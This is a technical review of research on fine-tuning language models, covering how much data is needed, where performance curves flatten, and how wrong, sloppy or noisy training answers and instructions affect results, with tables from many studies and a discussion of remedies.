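Small random subsets can produce most of the improvement that comes from fine-tuning on a full dataset. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 random examples, about 1% of OpenHermes and 2% of WildChat, and got 70% to 89% of the improvement from using the whole pool. Raising the number to 50,000 added half a point or less in the three comparisons with complete figures. Shu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a random 3.5% of two million examples scored within 0.7 points of one fine-tuned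 on all of them.

A random subset has about the same share of bad examples as its pool. If a model trained on the subset scores nearly as well as one trained on the full pool, most of the remaining examples must have taught the model little that the tests could detect. The result doesn't show that the pool was clean or that its bad examples were harmless, because both models trained on about the same share of bad examples.

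With Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that 10,000 random examples beat the full set on all three pools, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. A random subset has about the same proportion of bad examples as the full set, so that proportion can't explain the difference. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and training longer on these older public datasets may have undone some of that tuning. On the Alpaca pool, the random subset achieved more than half of the selected subset's gain over the full data.

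How redundant a pool is depends on the skill and the model. With Llama3-8B, training on all of OpenHermes instead of a random 10,000 examples raised the school mathematics score from about 57 to 73. With Qwen2-7B, the score fell slightly, from about 83 to 80. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 72 and Llama3-8B only 55, so the extra mathematics examples were probably redundant for Qwen2-7B but useful for Llama3-8B. A random sample may also include too few examples of rare topics, which an average over common benchmarks doesn't measure. If a million-example pool has 500 examples about tax law, a random 10,000 will contain about five.

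## Experiments that vary the number of examples

Comparing 10,000 examples with a whole pool gives only two points on a curve. To get more, researchers train copies of the same model on different numbers of examples and plot their scores. The curves vary widely. In one experiment, scores on factual questions peaked at 240 examples, while in another, scores on software repair kept rising through tens of thousands. Much of the difference comes from the skill being tested and the quality of the added examples, and some of the rest comes from how researchers count examples.

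### Instruction backtranslation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, showed early on that how much a model improves with more examples depends on the quality of the data. They started with 3,200 human-written examples and about 502,000 passages from web pages. A model trained to predict requests from answers wrote an instruction for each passage. A second model, trained on the 3,200 examples, rated each pair of instruction and passage on a five-point scale, and an improved version then repeated the rating. The strictest cut-off kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the pool.

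The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing amounts of this data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003. Adding unrated pairs brought no improvement. Adding pairs that passed the strictest cut-off kept raising the win rate, and neither this model nor the 65-billion-parameter version had levelled off at 40,000 pairs. The selected passages averaged 1,663 characters, against 1,722 for the whole pool, so longer training answers can't explain the result. AlpaGasus showed the same trend on a smaller scale, with performance improving as the number of highly rated examples rose from 3,000 to 6,000 to 9,229.

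The flat line for unrated data fits the mixture argument, since adding more unrated pairs leaves the share of bad examples unchanged.

The ratings were rough. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs and judged 20% of them good. Of the pairs the improved model picked from these, 52% were good, compared with 88% of GPT-4's picks. If that sample was typical, nearly half of the "high-quality" data was poor by that researcher's standard, yet adding more of it helped.

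To compare datasets, Li and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w = \alpha\log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate in percent, $N$ is the number of examples and $C$ moves the whole curve up or down. The scaling coefficient $\alpha$ sets the slope. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same number of points, whether from 1,000 examples to 2,000 or from 20,000 to 40,000.

| Dataset | Origin of the answers | Scaling coefficient |
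|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation, strictest cut-off | Web pages | 6.95 |
| Alpaca with new answers | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Web forums and the researchers | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | An older OpenAI model | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Existing language-task datasets | 0.22 |

The two versions of Alpaca are the most useful comparison because they differ mainly in the answers. Each doubling of the data adds 2.7 times as many points with GPT-4's answers as with the original ones. However, GPT-4 was also the judge and may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. FLAN's slope is close to zero, probably because its many short answers do little to teach a model to write the longer replies that score well.

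At each size, the researchers trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, so differences in training length don't explain the different slopes. But the formula can't represent a plateau or a fall, and it only summarizes the range they tested.

### Saturation at 4,000 examples

For *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo list the skills that a good assistant needs. They then drew random pairs of skills and had the same model write a demanding request and an answer for each pair. Producing 4,000 examples cost less than $600. The researchers report that performance rises quickly up to 1,000 examples and stops improving by 4,000.

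They attribute the plateau to the efficiency of the data. After training on 4,000 examples, a model wins nearly half of its comparisons with GPT-4 on new requests from the same pipeline, so it has little left to learn from GPT-4's answers to such requests and begins to overfit. On this account, bad examples don't cause the plateau.

The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 support the account for some models but not for LLaMA-3-8B:

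| Model | 1,000 examples | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 27.83% | 36.51% | 42.76% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.34% | 36.18% | 36.70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.58% | 36.18% | 40.05% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22.69% | 22.75% | 23.05% |

LLaMA-3-8B gained six points when the number of examples doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, so it looks like it could still improve with more. The other three models had levelled off by 1,000. The results also depend on the test, since LLaMA-3-8B's MT-Bench score hardly changed (7.15, 7.18 and 7.09). Overtraining probably didn't cause the flat curves, because the researchers saved the model after each of 15 epochs and kept the version that did best on 100 held-out questions.

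Other skills can change even when the chat score stays flat. Mistral-7B scored 37.98 on school mathematics before fine-tuning, then 35.10, 33.66 and 31.77 after training on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. LLaMA-2-13B, trained on the same data, improved from 22.74 to 27.45, 29.19 and 30.86.

### A peak at 240 examples

The earliest peak comes from a study of factual recall, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025). Ye, Yang and colleagues trained five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models to answer short questions about locations without looking anything up. They measured how often each original model completed each fact correctly, then sorted the facts into five groups, from never right to nearly always right. They trained the models on each group separately for one epoch, using sets of 60 or more examples.

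They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples whichever group they used, and was close to its lowest after training on a whole group. Their headline figure is a fall of up to 14% between 240 and 1,920 examples, but that compares 240 half-known facts with 1,920 unknown ones. With unknown facts at both sizes, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell by 8.86 percentage points on average across repeated runs. Their closer analysis of individual models shows how much the fall depends on what the model already knew:

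| How often LLaMA-3-8B already completed the training facts | Accuracy after 240 examples | After 1,920 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.33% | 44.96% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 57.96% | 52.43% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.32% | 58.80% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.12% | 57.70% |
| More than 75% | 53.97% | 55.22% |

The models trained on 1,920 examples took eight times as many steps as those trained on 240, but longer training can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy didn't fall when the models were trained on the most familiar facts. Training on unfamiliar facts seems to disturb what a model already knows. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, LLaMA-3-8B answered 83.46% of the questions it had originally known well, compared with 93.19% after training on 1,920 familiar facts. When the researchers reset the fifth of the weights that had changed most, the score of 44.96% rose to 54.81%.

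The number 240 doesn't carry over to other uses of instruction tuning. These models needed to learn only a question format and very short answers, since pretraining had supplied the knowledge. A model that must learn to hold a conversation or repair software has more to learn from its examples. However, unfamiliar facts could well do the same damage in a general instruction set. Every answer in the unknown group was correct, so a filter for accuracy would have kept them all. This resembles the interference model, in which correct examples can damage existing skills.

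Performance on another narrow task, thematic analysis (finding the recurring themes in a body of text), levelled off almost as early but did not fall. In *SFT-TA* (2025), the fine-tuned models' win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples. Increasing the number to 900 mainly made the results more consistent from run to run.

### Scores that kept rising

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports scores that kept rising up to the largest training set. The researchers generated 9,625 training samples from 3,515 documents to make a model better at using the information in its prompt. They trained on random subsets, each containing all the smaller ones. The model scored 13.7 before training, 16.0 with 100 samples, 20.2 with 1,000 and 22.8 with all 9,625. The gains were slowing, as the first tenfold increase in samples added 4.2 points and the next, nearly tenfold, added 2.6.

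The gain was much larger in software repair. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on complete records of two stronger models exploring code repositories, editing files and running tests. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. They report that the share solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training data grew from nothing to 60,000 samples, with little further gain after 48,000. The number of steps the model needed per problem also fell, from 115 to about 94.

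The 60,000 samples probably include repeated passes over the same examples. The researchers list 12,567 records in their final training set and trained for five epochs, which makes about 63,000 passes over individual records. If so, the plateau began late in the fourth epoch, and the curve shows the effect of training for longer rather than of collecting more data. The starting figure of 6.2% also comes from a different agent framework (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files), so the change of framework may explain part of the rise.

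Repetition experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their model, trained on reasoning from Qwen3-8B, averaged 10.6% after one pass over 6,400 examples and 24.1% after four passes. One pass over 25,600 examples, which takes as many updates as the four passes, gave only 13.3%. A curve drawn from single passes would therefore greatly exaggerate how many examples the model needs.

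Song and colleagues also filtered the software data heavily, keeping about 24% of 52,845 successful records. They removed very long records and invalid commands, and dropped problems that the stronger models had solved on every attempt. Without this last filter, the trained model solved 54.2% of the benchmark instead of 57.8%, a difference of 18 problems. The records this filter removed had also passed all their tests, so the gain came from choosing more useful examples, not from removing wrong ones.

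### Doubling a mixed-quality set

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models with different amounts of reasoning data, then fine-tuned them on 4.8 million reasoning examples. In one experiment they doubled the fine-tuning data, using a large collection of mixed quality. In another they started with examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens and added 0.4% more from a carefully curated collection.

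| Fine-tuning data | Average | Mathematics | Science | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 32.84 | 28.38 | 35.22 | 10.16 | 57.61 |
| Mixed quality, doubled | 32.99 | 23.46 | 39.65 | 11.75 | 57.10 |
| Long answers only | 42.66 | 60.95 | 47.29 | 22.54 | 39.87 |
| Long answers plus 0.4% curated | 43.04 | 61.61 | 45.78 | 22.53 | 42.23 |

Doubling the mixed data lowered the mathematics score by 4.92 points, while the small curated addition raised it by 0.66. Akter and colleagues conclude that adding data indiscriminately can do harm and that small, targeted additions help. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The curated addition raised the average score by only 0.38 points and lowered the science score by 1.51. Changes this small need repeated training runs to confirm. The two experiments also began with different datasets,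 so they don't compare good and bad additions to the same data.

The researchers suggest that noisy or shallow examples dilute the useful ones, but doubling a set with more of the same mixture doesn't change the proportions. A likelier explanation is that longer training on short solutions moved the model further from the step-by-step reasoning that hard mathematics needs. This fits the large gap in mathematics scores between the mixed set (28.38) and the long-answer set (60.95).

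The effect of adding data also depends on prior training. Pretraining for the model in the table had already included the mixed collection, so much of the extra data may have been redundant. Doubling the fine-tuning data for a model pretrained without any reasoning data raised its average score from 26.62 to 34.01 and its mathematics score from 34.48 to 48.05, although it became worse at following instructions.

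### Coverage and depth

The number of examples may matter less than how many kinds of request they include and how much a model learns from each example. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) call these properties coverage and depth, and measure them in a pool of two million instructions.

For coverage, they placed every instruction on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into 500 by 500 cells. A set's coverage is the number of cells it occupies, not counting cells with a single instruction. For depth, they fine-tuned a model on a small random sample and measured how far the loss on each remaining example fell. An example's depth is

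$$\text{depth}=\frac{\text{fall in loss}}{\text{answer tokens}}\times\text{number of skills required}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens stops long answers from scoring highly just because they are long. The researchers then ranked each example only against others in the same part of the map, because typical losses differ between subjects such as mathematics and creative writing.

The researchers built 36 training sets of 20,000 examples with different combinations of coverage and depth, and fine-tuned a model on each. Coverage and depth together explained more than 70% of the variation in loss on held-out examples. That figure probably overstates their importance in ordinary datasets, because the researchers designed the sets to differ in these two ways. Held-out loss can also be misleading, as it was with LIMA.

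The idea does help to explain why curves flatten. When Wu and colleagues increased a random sample from 10,000 to 500,000 examples, average depth stayed about the same and coverage grew. But random draws come mostly from the crowded parts of the map, so new kinds of request arrive more and more slowly. With this broad pool, scores on two chat tests were still rising at 500,000. With a pool of about 650,000 mathematics examples, random additions stopped helping much sooner:

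| Mathematics examples | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.38% | 59.14% | 58.64% |
| Selected for coverage and depth | 62.24% | 63.56% | 64.92% |

The researchers divided the map into as many cells as they wanted examples and selected the deepest example from each. The model trained on 20,000 selected examples beat the one trained on 100,000 random ones, and its score kept rising as they added more selected examples. So even when adding random examples stops helping, the pool may still contain examples that would improve the model. However, as with other new selection methods, the evidence comes from the people who invented the method.

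### Flattening and decline

The table lists where each curve flattened, or where it began to fall.

| Study | Task | Data quality | Range tested | Where the curve flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chat | Web text, unrated | Samples from a pool of 502,133 | No gain from adding data |
| Li and colleagues | Chat | Web text, highly rated | 100 to about 40,000 | Still rising |
| Kaur and colleagues | Chat | Written by GPT-4-Turbo | 1,000 to 4,000 | By 1,000 for most models; LLaMA-3-8B still rising |
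| Ye and colleagues | Factual questions | Correct, but unknown to the model | 60 to about 18,000 | Peak at 240, then a fall |
| *SFT-TA* | Thematic analysis | Labelled examples | 100 to 900 | About 300 |
| *Learning to Learn from Context* | Using information in the prompt | Generated from documents | 100 to 9,625 | Still rising |
| Song and colleagues | Software repair | Passed all tests, filtered for difficulty | 0 to 60,000, probably counting repeats | About 48,000 |
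| Akter and colleagues | Reasoning | Mixed | 4.8 million, then doubled | Average flat; mathematics fell |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | Random sample | 20,000 to 100,000 | About 50,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chat | Random sample | 10,000 to 500,000 | Still rising |

If a curve flattens, the added examples appear redundant on that test. They waste computation but do no measurable harm, and a developer can keep them in case they help with something the test doesn't cover. If the curve falls, the added examples have made the model worse at the tested skill. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. The half-point drop in mathematics between 50,000 and 100,000 random examples is too small to count as a decline. When Akter and colleagues doubled their data, the average stayed flat but hid what looks like a real decline.

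Even a clear decline in performance doesn't show that the added examples were bad. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a random 5,200 examples from the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and on all 52,002. The model trained on the full set did worse on all three chat tests. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 8.64%, against 11.10% for the model trained on the smaller set. Since the smaller set was a random sample, a difference in the share of bad examples is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers trained for up to 15 epochs on the smaller set and three on the full one, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

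Long training can still do harm when the answers are poor. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their experiment with reasoning written by Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model than Qwen3-8B. When they raised the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600, the best score across all combinations of examples and epochs fell. They compare this to a known problem in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers eventually starts to copy the mistakes in them.

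## Experiments that replace good answers with poor ones

Replacement experiments measure the harm from bad examples more directly than filtering experiments do, because the researchers know which examples are bad. However, only some replacement experiments also measure the effect of losing the good answers.

### Short and sloppy answers

Kaur and colleagues imitated careless annotators by taking 2,000 examples from their GPT-4-Turbo dataset and replacing the answers in 20% of them, either with one-paragraph answers or with deliberately sloppy, unhelpful ones. In the paper's example of a sloppy answer, a user wants help with a presentation on cultural sensitivity for a job interview. The reply suggests talking about respect and "being nice to each other", and advises the user to keep it vague.

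They did this with two versions of the dataset. For the first, GPT-4-Turbo extracted a list of skills from two older datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. For the second, it came up with the list itself. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the requests and the good answers in both versions. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

| Version | Training answers | Length-controlled win rate | Average reply (characters) | MT-Bench |
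|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All good | 31.57% | 2,817 | 7.04 |
| First | 20% short | 23.93% | 1,746 | 6.69 |
| First | 20% sloppy | 0.77% | 1,104 | 5.01 |
| Second | All good | 36.18% | 2,936 | 7.20 |
| Second | 20% short | 31.61% | 2,336 | 7.32 |
| Second | 20% sloppy | 24.60% | 2,435 | 6.90 |

Having fewer good answers can't explain these losses, because training on only 1,000 good examples gave higher win rates (27.48% with the first version and 38.34% with the second) than training on 1,600 good examples and 400 poor ones. With this data, discarding the poor answers would have worked better than training on them.

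The paper also reports scores on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, but it lists the same score, -47.50, for both models trained on sloppy answers. At least one is probably a copying error, so the WildBench scores aren't reliable evidence of how bad the collapse in the first version was.

### More than a proportional loss

If the model copied the mixture in its training data, about a fifth of its replies would be short or sloppy and the rest would stay the same. The reply lengths rule this out for the first version. Even if a fifth of the replies were empty, the average would fall only from 2,817 characters to 2,254, but with short answers in the training set it fell to 1,746.

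MT-Bench scores allow a similar check for sloppy answers. The lowest grade is 1, so if a fifth of the replies got that grade and the rest were unaffected, the first version's score would fall from 7.04 to about 5.83. The actual score was lower, at 5.01.

The printed examples allow a rough estimate of how far each habit spread. The short one has about 630 characters and the sloppy one about 720. If these are typical, and each reply is either entirely normal or entirely in the poor style, the average lengths imply the following shares:

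| Version | Poor answers in training | Implied share of short replies | Implied share of sloppy replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 49% | 82% |
| Second | 20% | 26% | 23% |

In the first version, the model wrote much of its output in the poor style, while in the second it came close to reproducing the mixture of good and poor answers in its training data. The estimate is crude, since the model may instead have shortened all its replies somewhat. Either way, the first version's result contradicts the prediction that quality falls linearly with the share of bad examples.

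### Wrong answers at 20%, 30% and 40%

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used simpler tasks but tested more than one share of wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, find the answer to a question in a passage, and translate English into French. Each training set had 10,000 examples, or 20,000 for translation. They made answers wrong by reversing a review's label or substituting an answer or translation from elsewhere in the data. In one example, the Eiffel Tower's construction date changes from 1889 to "the 10th century".

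| Task and model | All correct | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
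| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The scores measure accuracy for reviews and overlap with the correct text for the other two tasks. With 20% wrong answers, all nine scores were 0.1 to 7.1 points lower than with clean data.

The models always chose the most likely next token, as at temperature 0, so a perfectly fitted model should have ignored reversed labels until they passed 50%. With 20% of labels reversed, Qwen2 came fairly close to this, scoring 90.7%, whereas a model that reversed its answers at the same rate would have scored about 77%. With 40% reversed, Qwen2 scored 57.7%, about what such a model would score. This was probably because the correct label was only slightly more common than the wrong one, and a model trained on 10,000 different reviews can't estimate such a small margin reliably.

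The translation results fit the prediction about scattered errors. The wrong translations were unrelated sentences with little in common, and the two newer models lost only about two points when 40% of the translations were replaced. The wrong answers to questions were scattered too, but Qwen2 lost 18 points. One possible reason is that a randomly chosen answer usually doesn't appear in the passage, so training on it may make the model less likely to draw its answers from the passage.

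Some of the results are hard to explain as effects of added noise. Llama-2's score on questions fell to 52.2 at 30% noise, then recovered to 73.9 at 40%, and its review accuracy at 30% was higher than with clean data. To investigate, the researchers trained Llama-2 on reviews with three more random seeds, reversing 40% of the labels each time. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 94.0% to 94.5% for clean data with the same seeds. A single run at a high noise level is therefore weak evidence about that level, and the dips and recoveries are probably mostly due to chance.

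The damage also depended on which labels were reversed. GPT-2's accuracy fell to 75.5% when the researchers reversed the labels of 40% of the reviews, chosen for their large influence on the model, compared with 82.3% when they chose the 40% at random. The main results for GPT-2 match the 75.5% figure, so they may overstate the damage from ordinary labelling mistakes.

### Bad answers or lost good ones

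*Corrupted but Not Broken* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest control, using models that answer questions about images. The researchers had GPT-4o write incorrect answers for part of a 100,000-example training set. A model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 61.7 on 11 tests when trained on clean data and 39.1 when 60% of the answers were wrong. The same model trained on just 40,000 clean examples scored 59.3. Losing the good answers therefore accounts for 2.4 points of the drop, and the wrong answers account for the other 20.2.

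Gou and colleagues also varied which types of task contained the errors. They kept the overall share of wrong answers at 60% but left one type of task clean, such as multiple-choice questions or conversation. The model then did about as well on that type as a model trained entirely on clean data. This supports the idea that the share of bad answers on similar prompts matters more than the share in the whole set.

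The measured harm also depends on the test. With 50% wrong answers spread across all tasks, accuracy fell from 59.2 to 41.9 on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, but only from 75.5 to 74.0 on a multiple-choice science test.

### Why two similar datasets reacted differently

Kaur and colleagues suggest that higher-quality data gives some protection against poor answers, since the second version had better skills and lost less. But the two versions were very similar. The same model wrote the good answers for both, which averaged 1,645 and 1,606 characters, and the win rates with clean data differed by less than five points. These differences seem too small to explain why the second version lost 12 points and the first lost 31.

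Chance is a more plausible explanation for the sloppy-answer result than it first appears. Kaur and colleagues trained on four separate sets of 1,000 clean examples and got win rates between 27.5% and 29.2%, which suggests that the training is stable. But the reversed reviews show that training that is stable with clean data can be very unstable with bad data. Repeating the sloppy-answer experiment with several seeds would test whether chance explains the result.

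Stopping training at the wrong time is a less likely cause, since the researchers picked the best of each model's 15 checkpoints. With 4,000 clean examples from the first version, even the checkpoint saved after one epoch had a win rate of 14.8%. A model whose chosen checkpoint has a win rate of only 0.77% probably picked up the poor style early, unless the researchers chose the wrong checkpoint based on the held-out prompts.

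Another possible cause is the way sloppy answers begin. The printed example opens with "Oh". If many others do too, while good answers begin in dozens of ways, a model sampled at low temperature could produce that opening most of the time and continue in the same style. Small differences in how the good answers begin could determine whether this happens, which would explain why similar datasets gave such different results. This is easy to test, because if it is right, sampling at temperature 1 should bring back most of the good replies.

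The safest reading for a developer is that a dataset with 20% sloppy answers can seriously harm a model and occasionally ruin it. The 0.77% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the usual damage.

### Wrong answers with sound reasoning

Some errors, such as the wrong mathematical solutions that Kopiczko and colleagues used, do very little harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted different parts of long mathematical solutions to find out which matter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions from another reasoning model. In the table, the percentages for digits and steps are the share changed within each solution.

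| Training solutions | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| All correct | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| 33% of reasoning steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps affected by inserting others | 44.5 |

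Training only on solutions with wrong final answers still produced two thirds of the gain that came from training on correct ones. Part of the remaining gap comes from AIME 2024, where ten percentage points equal only three problems.

The digits are an example of scattered errors. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so when 70% of the digits are replaced, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally likely, and the model's score collapses.

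Shuffling two thirds of the steps removed nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning, even though each step was unchanged. The model seems to have learned mostly what Li and colleagues call structure, meaning the order in which a solution tries something, checks it and backtracks. A filter that checks only the final answer would reject many useful solutions and keep some incoherent ones. However, this result concerns long reasoning from a model that could already do mathematics, whereas a short factual answer that is wrong has no such structure to learn from.

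### Errors in the instructions

Damaged instructions do much less harm than wrong answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also tested typing and grammatical errors in the inputs, with the answers left unchanged. Across all 54 combinations of task, model, error type and share of inputs damaged, scores fell by at most 2.0 points, and many rose slightly. However, the errors were mild, affecting about 10% of the words in a damaged input for typing errors and about 15% for grammatical ones, whereas a damaged answer was completely wrong.

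Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged instructions more severely. They combined the GPT-4 version of Alpaca with two other datasets to get 122,806 examples, then damaged the instructions in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The six kinds of damage included deleting, shuffling or misspelling a quarter of the words in the instruction. They left the answers intact, along with any text that the instruction referred to, such as a paragraph to rewrite. The table gives scores on undamaged test instructions.

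| Model and test | Untuned | 0% damaged | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 65.8 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 64.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 75.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BBH | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
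| Llama-3.1-70B, school mathematics | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

Scores did not trend downward, even when all the training instructions were damaged. Training on damaged instructions often slightly improved scores on damaged test instructions. When every MMLU instruction contained errors, Llama-3.1-70B scored 72.8 after training on damaged instructions and 71.4 after training on clean ones.

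These tests would miss some kinds of harm. Instruction tuning hardly changed the smaller model's MMLU score, so poor answers in the tuning data couldn't lower it much either. The prompts also included worked examples, which show the model what to do even if it follows instructions badly.

A smaller experiment is more convincing. Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and tested it on TruthfulQA, which measures whether answers are both true and informative. Training on normal instructions raised the score from 33.5% to 60.2%, so this test clearly responds to tuning. When the words of every instruction were shuffled, training raised it to 61.3%.

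The researchers suggest that damaged instructions stop a model from relying too much on particular wording. A simpler reason for the lack of harm is that the loss covers only the answer, so the model is never trained to reproduce a misspelt instruction. A shuffled instruction also keeps all its words, and the accompanying text often makes the task obvious.

Translation shows the same difference between inputs and answers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that low-quality machine translations did harm as training answers, and did more in languages the model knew well than in languages that were rare in pretraining. They also found that 32 good sentence pairs were enough for Llama-2-7B to match general chat models at translation. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis and suggest that poor answers teach a model to use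 an existing skill badly, so they do less harm in a language the model can hardly write.

Developers should therefore set separate thresholds for errors in answers and errors in instructions. A 20% share of wrong answers lowered every score in the noise study, while no share of damaged instructions clearly lowered scores in these experiments. Developers can spend less effort correcting users' spelling than checking answers, except when an instruction is so badly damaged that its meaning changes, because the answer paired with it is then wrong.

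### When fine-tuning is worse than none

Fine-tuning on data that includes bad answers can improve a model, though less than clean data would. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on data with 30%, 50% and 70% wrong answers. They trained separately on each dataset, including PubMedQA (medical research questions) and FPB (financial text). The last column shows the results with their remedy.

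| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong | RobustFT, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, FPB | 39.9 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 31.3 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, PubMedQA | 57.8 | 63.2 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, MMLU | 54.9 | 55.0 | 48.4 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 | 75.6 |
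| Llama-3.1 8B, MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 68.0 |

How many wrong answers a dataset can contain and still improve a model depends on how good the model already is. On PubMedQA, training with 30% wrong answers helped the 3-billion-parameter model but made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. On financial text, the smaller model still improved when half the answers were wrong. A stronger model gains less from the correct answers and is harmed more by the wrong ones, so a dataset that was worth using a few years ago may make current models worse.

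Luo and colleagues say that 30% noise reduces performance by 8.9%, based on a drop in MMLU score from 65.3 before fine-tuning to 59.5 after. This comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on clean answers, so the errors may do more harm than that figure shows.

### Remedies

RobustFT tries to find the wrong answers and replace them before training, without help from a stronger model:

1. The model answers every training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
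2. A checker compares both answers with the one in the dataset. If they are consistent, the example counts as reliable.
3. For each remaining example, the model answers again with a few similar reliable examples in its prompt.
4. A reviewer combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a replacement.
5. The method keeps the half of the replacements in which the model was most confident and trains on them together with the reliable examples.

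With this method, Llama-3.1 8B scored 68.2, 68.0 and 67.6 on MMLU when 30%, 50% and 70% of the training answers were wrong. The checker and the confidence filter contributed most to the gain. At 30%, removing the checker lowered the score to 65.3, the same as before fine-tuning, and removing the filter lowered it to 65.7. Removing the reviewer lowered it by only 0.2 points.

The scores are almost the same whether 30% or 70% of the answers are correct. This is impressive, but it probably means that most of the gain comes from the model's own answers rather than from the dataset. The method should work well when the model can already answer most of the questions, but badly when the dataset is meant to teach something new, because the checker would flag correct but unfamiliar answers as suspicious.

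Gou and colleagues instead repair the model after training on the bad data. They ask the trained model whether each answer in its training set is correct, select the answers it is most confident are correct, and continue training on those. When half the training answers were wrong, this raised the average score from 49.1 to 60.2, close to the 61.7 from clean data. Models trained on some wrong answers were better at spotting them than a model trained only on clean data. When the selection was strict enough to keep only a quarter of the correct answers, more than 90% of the answers selected by the larger models were correct. The smallest model they tried, with 0.5 billion parameters, could not judge answers well enough for this to work.

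Older methods for noisy labels did much worse on the same data. Two loss functions designed to resist errors scored 47.3 and 51.0. Three methods that favour examples with a low loss during training scored between 46.2 and 48.0, below the 49.1 from fine-tuning with no method for handling noise.

A model trained on wrong answers also seems to keep most of its ability to answer correctly. Gou and colleagues identified weights that mattered a lot for the wrong answers but not for correct ones. Disabling these weights, 1.4% of the total, raised the score of the model trained on 60% wrong answers from 39.1 to 57.1. A developer who discovers bad data after training may therefore not need to start again, at least if some clean examples are available.

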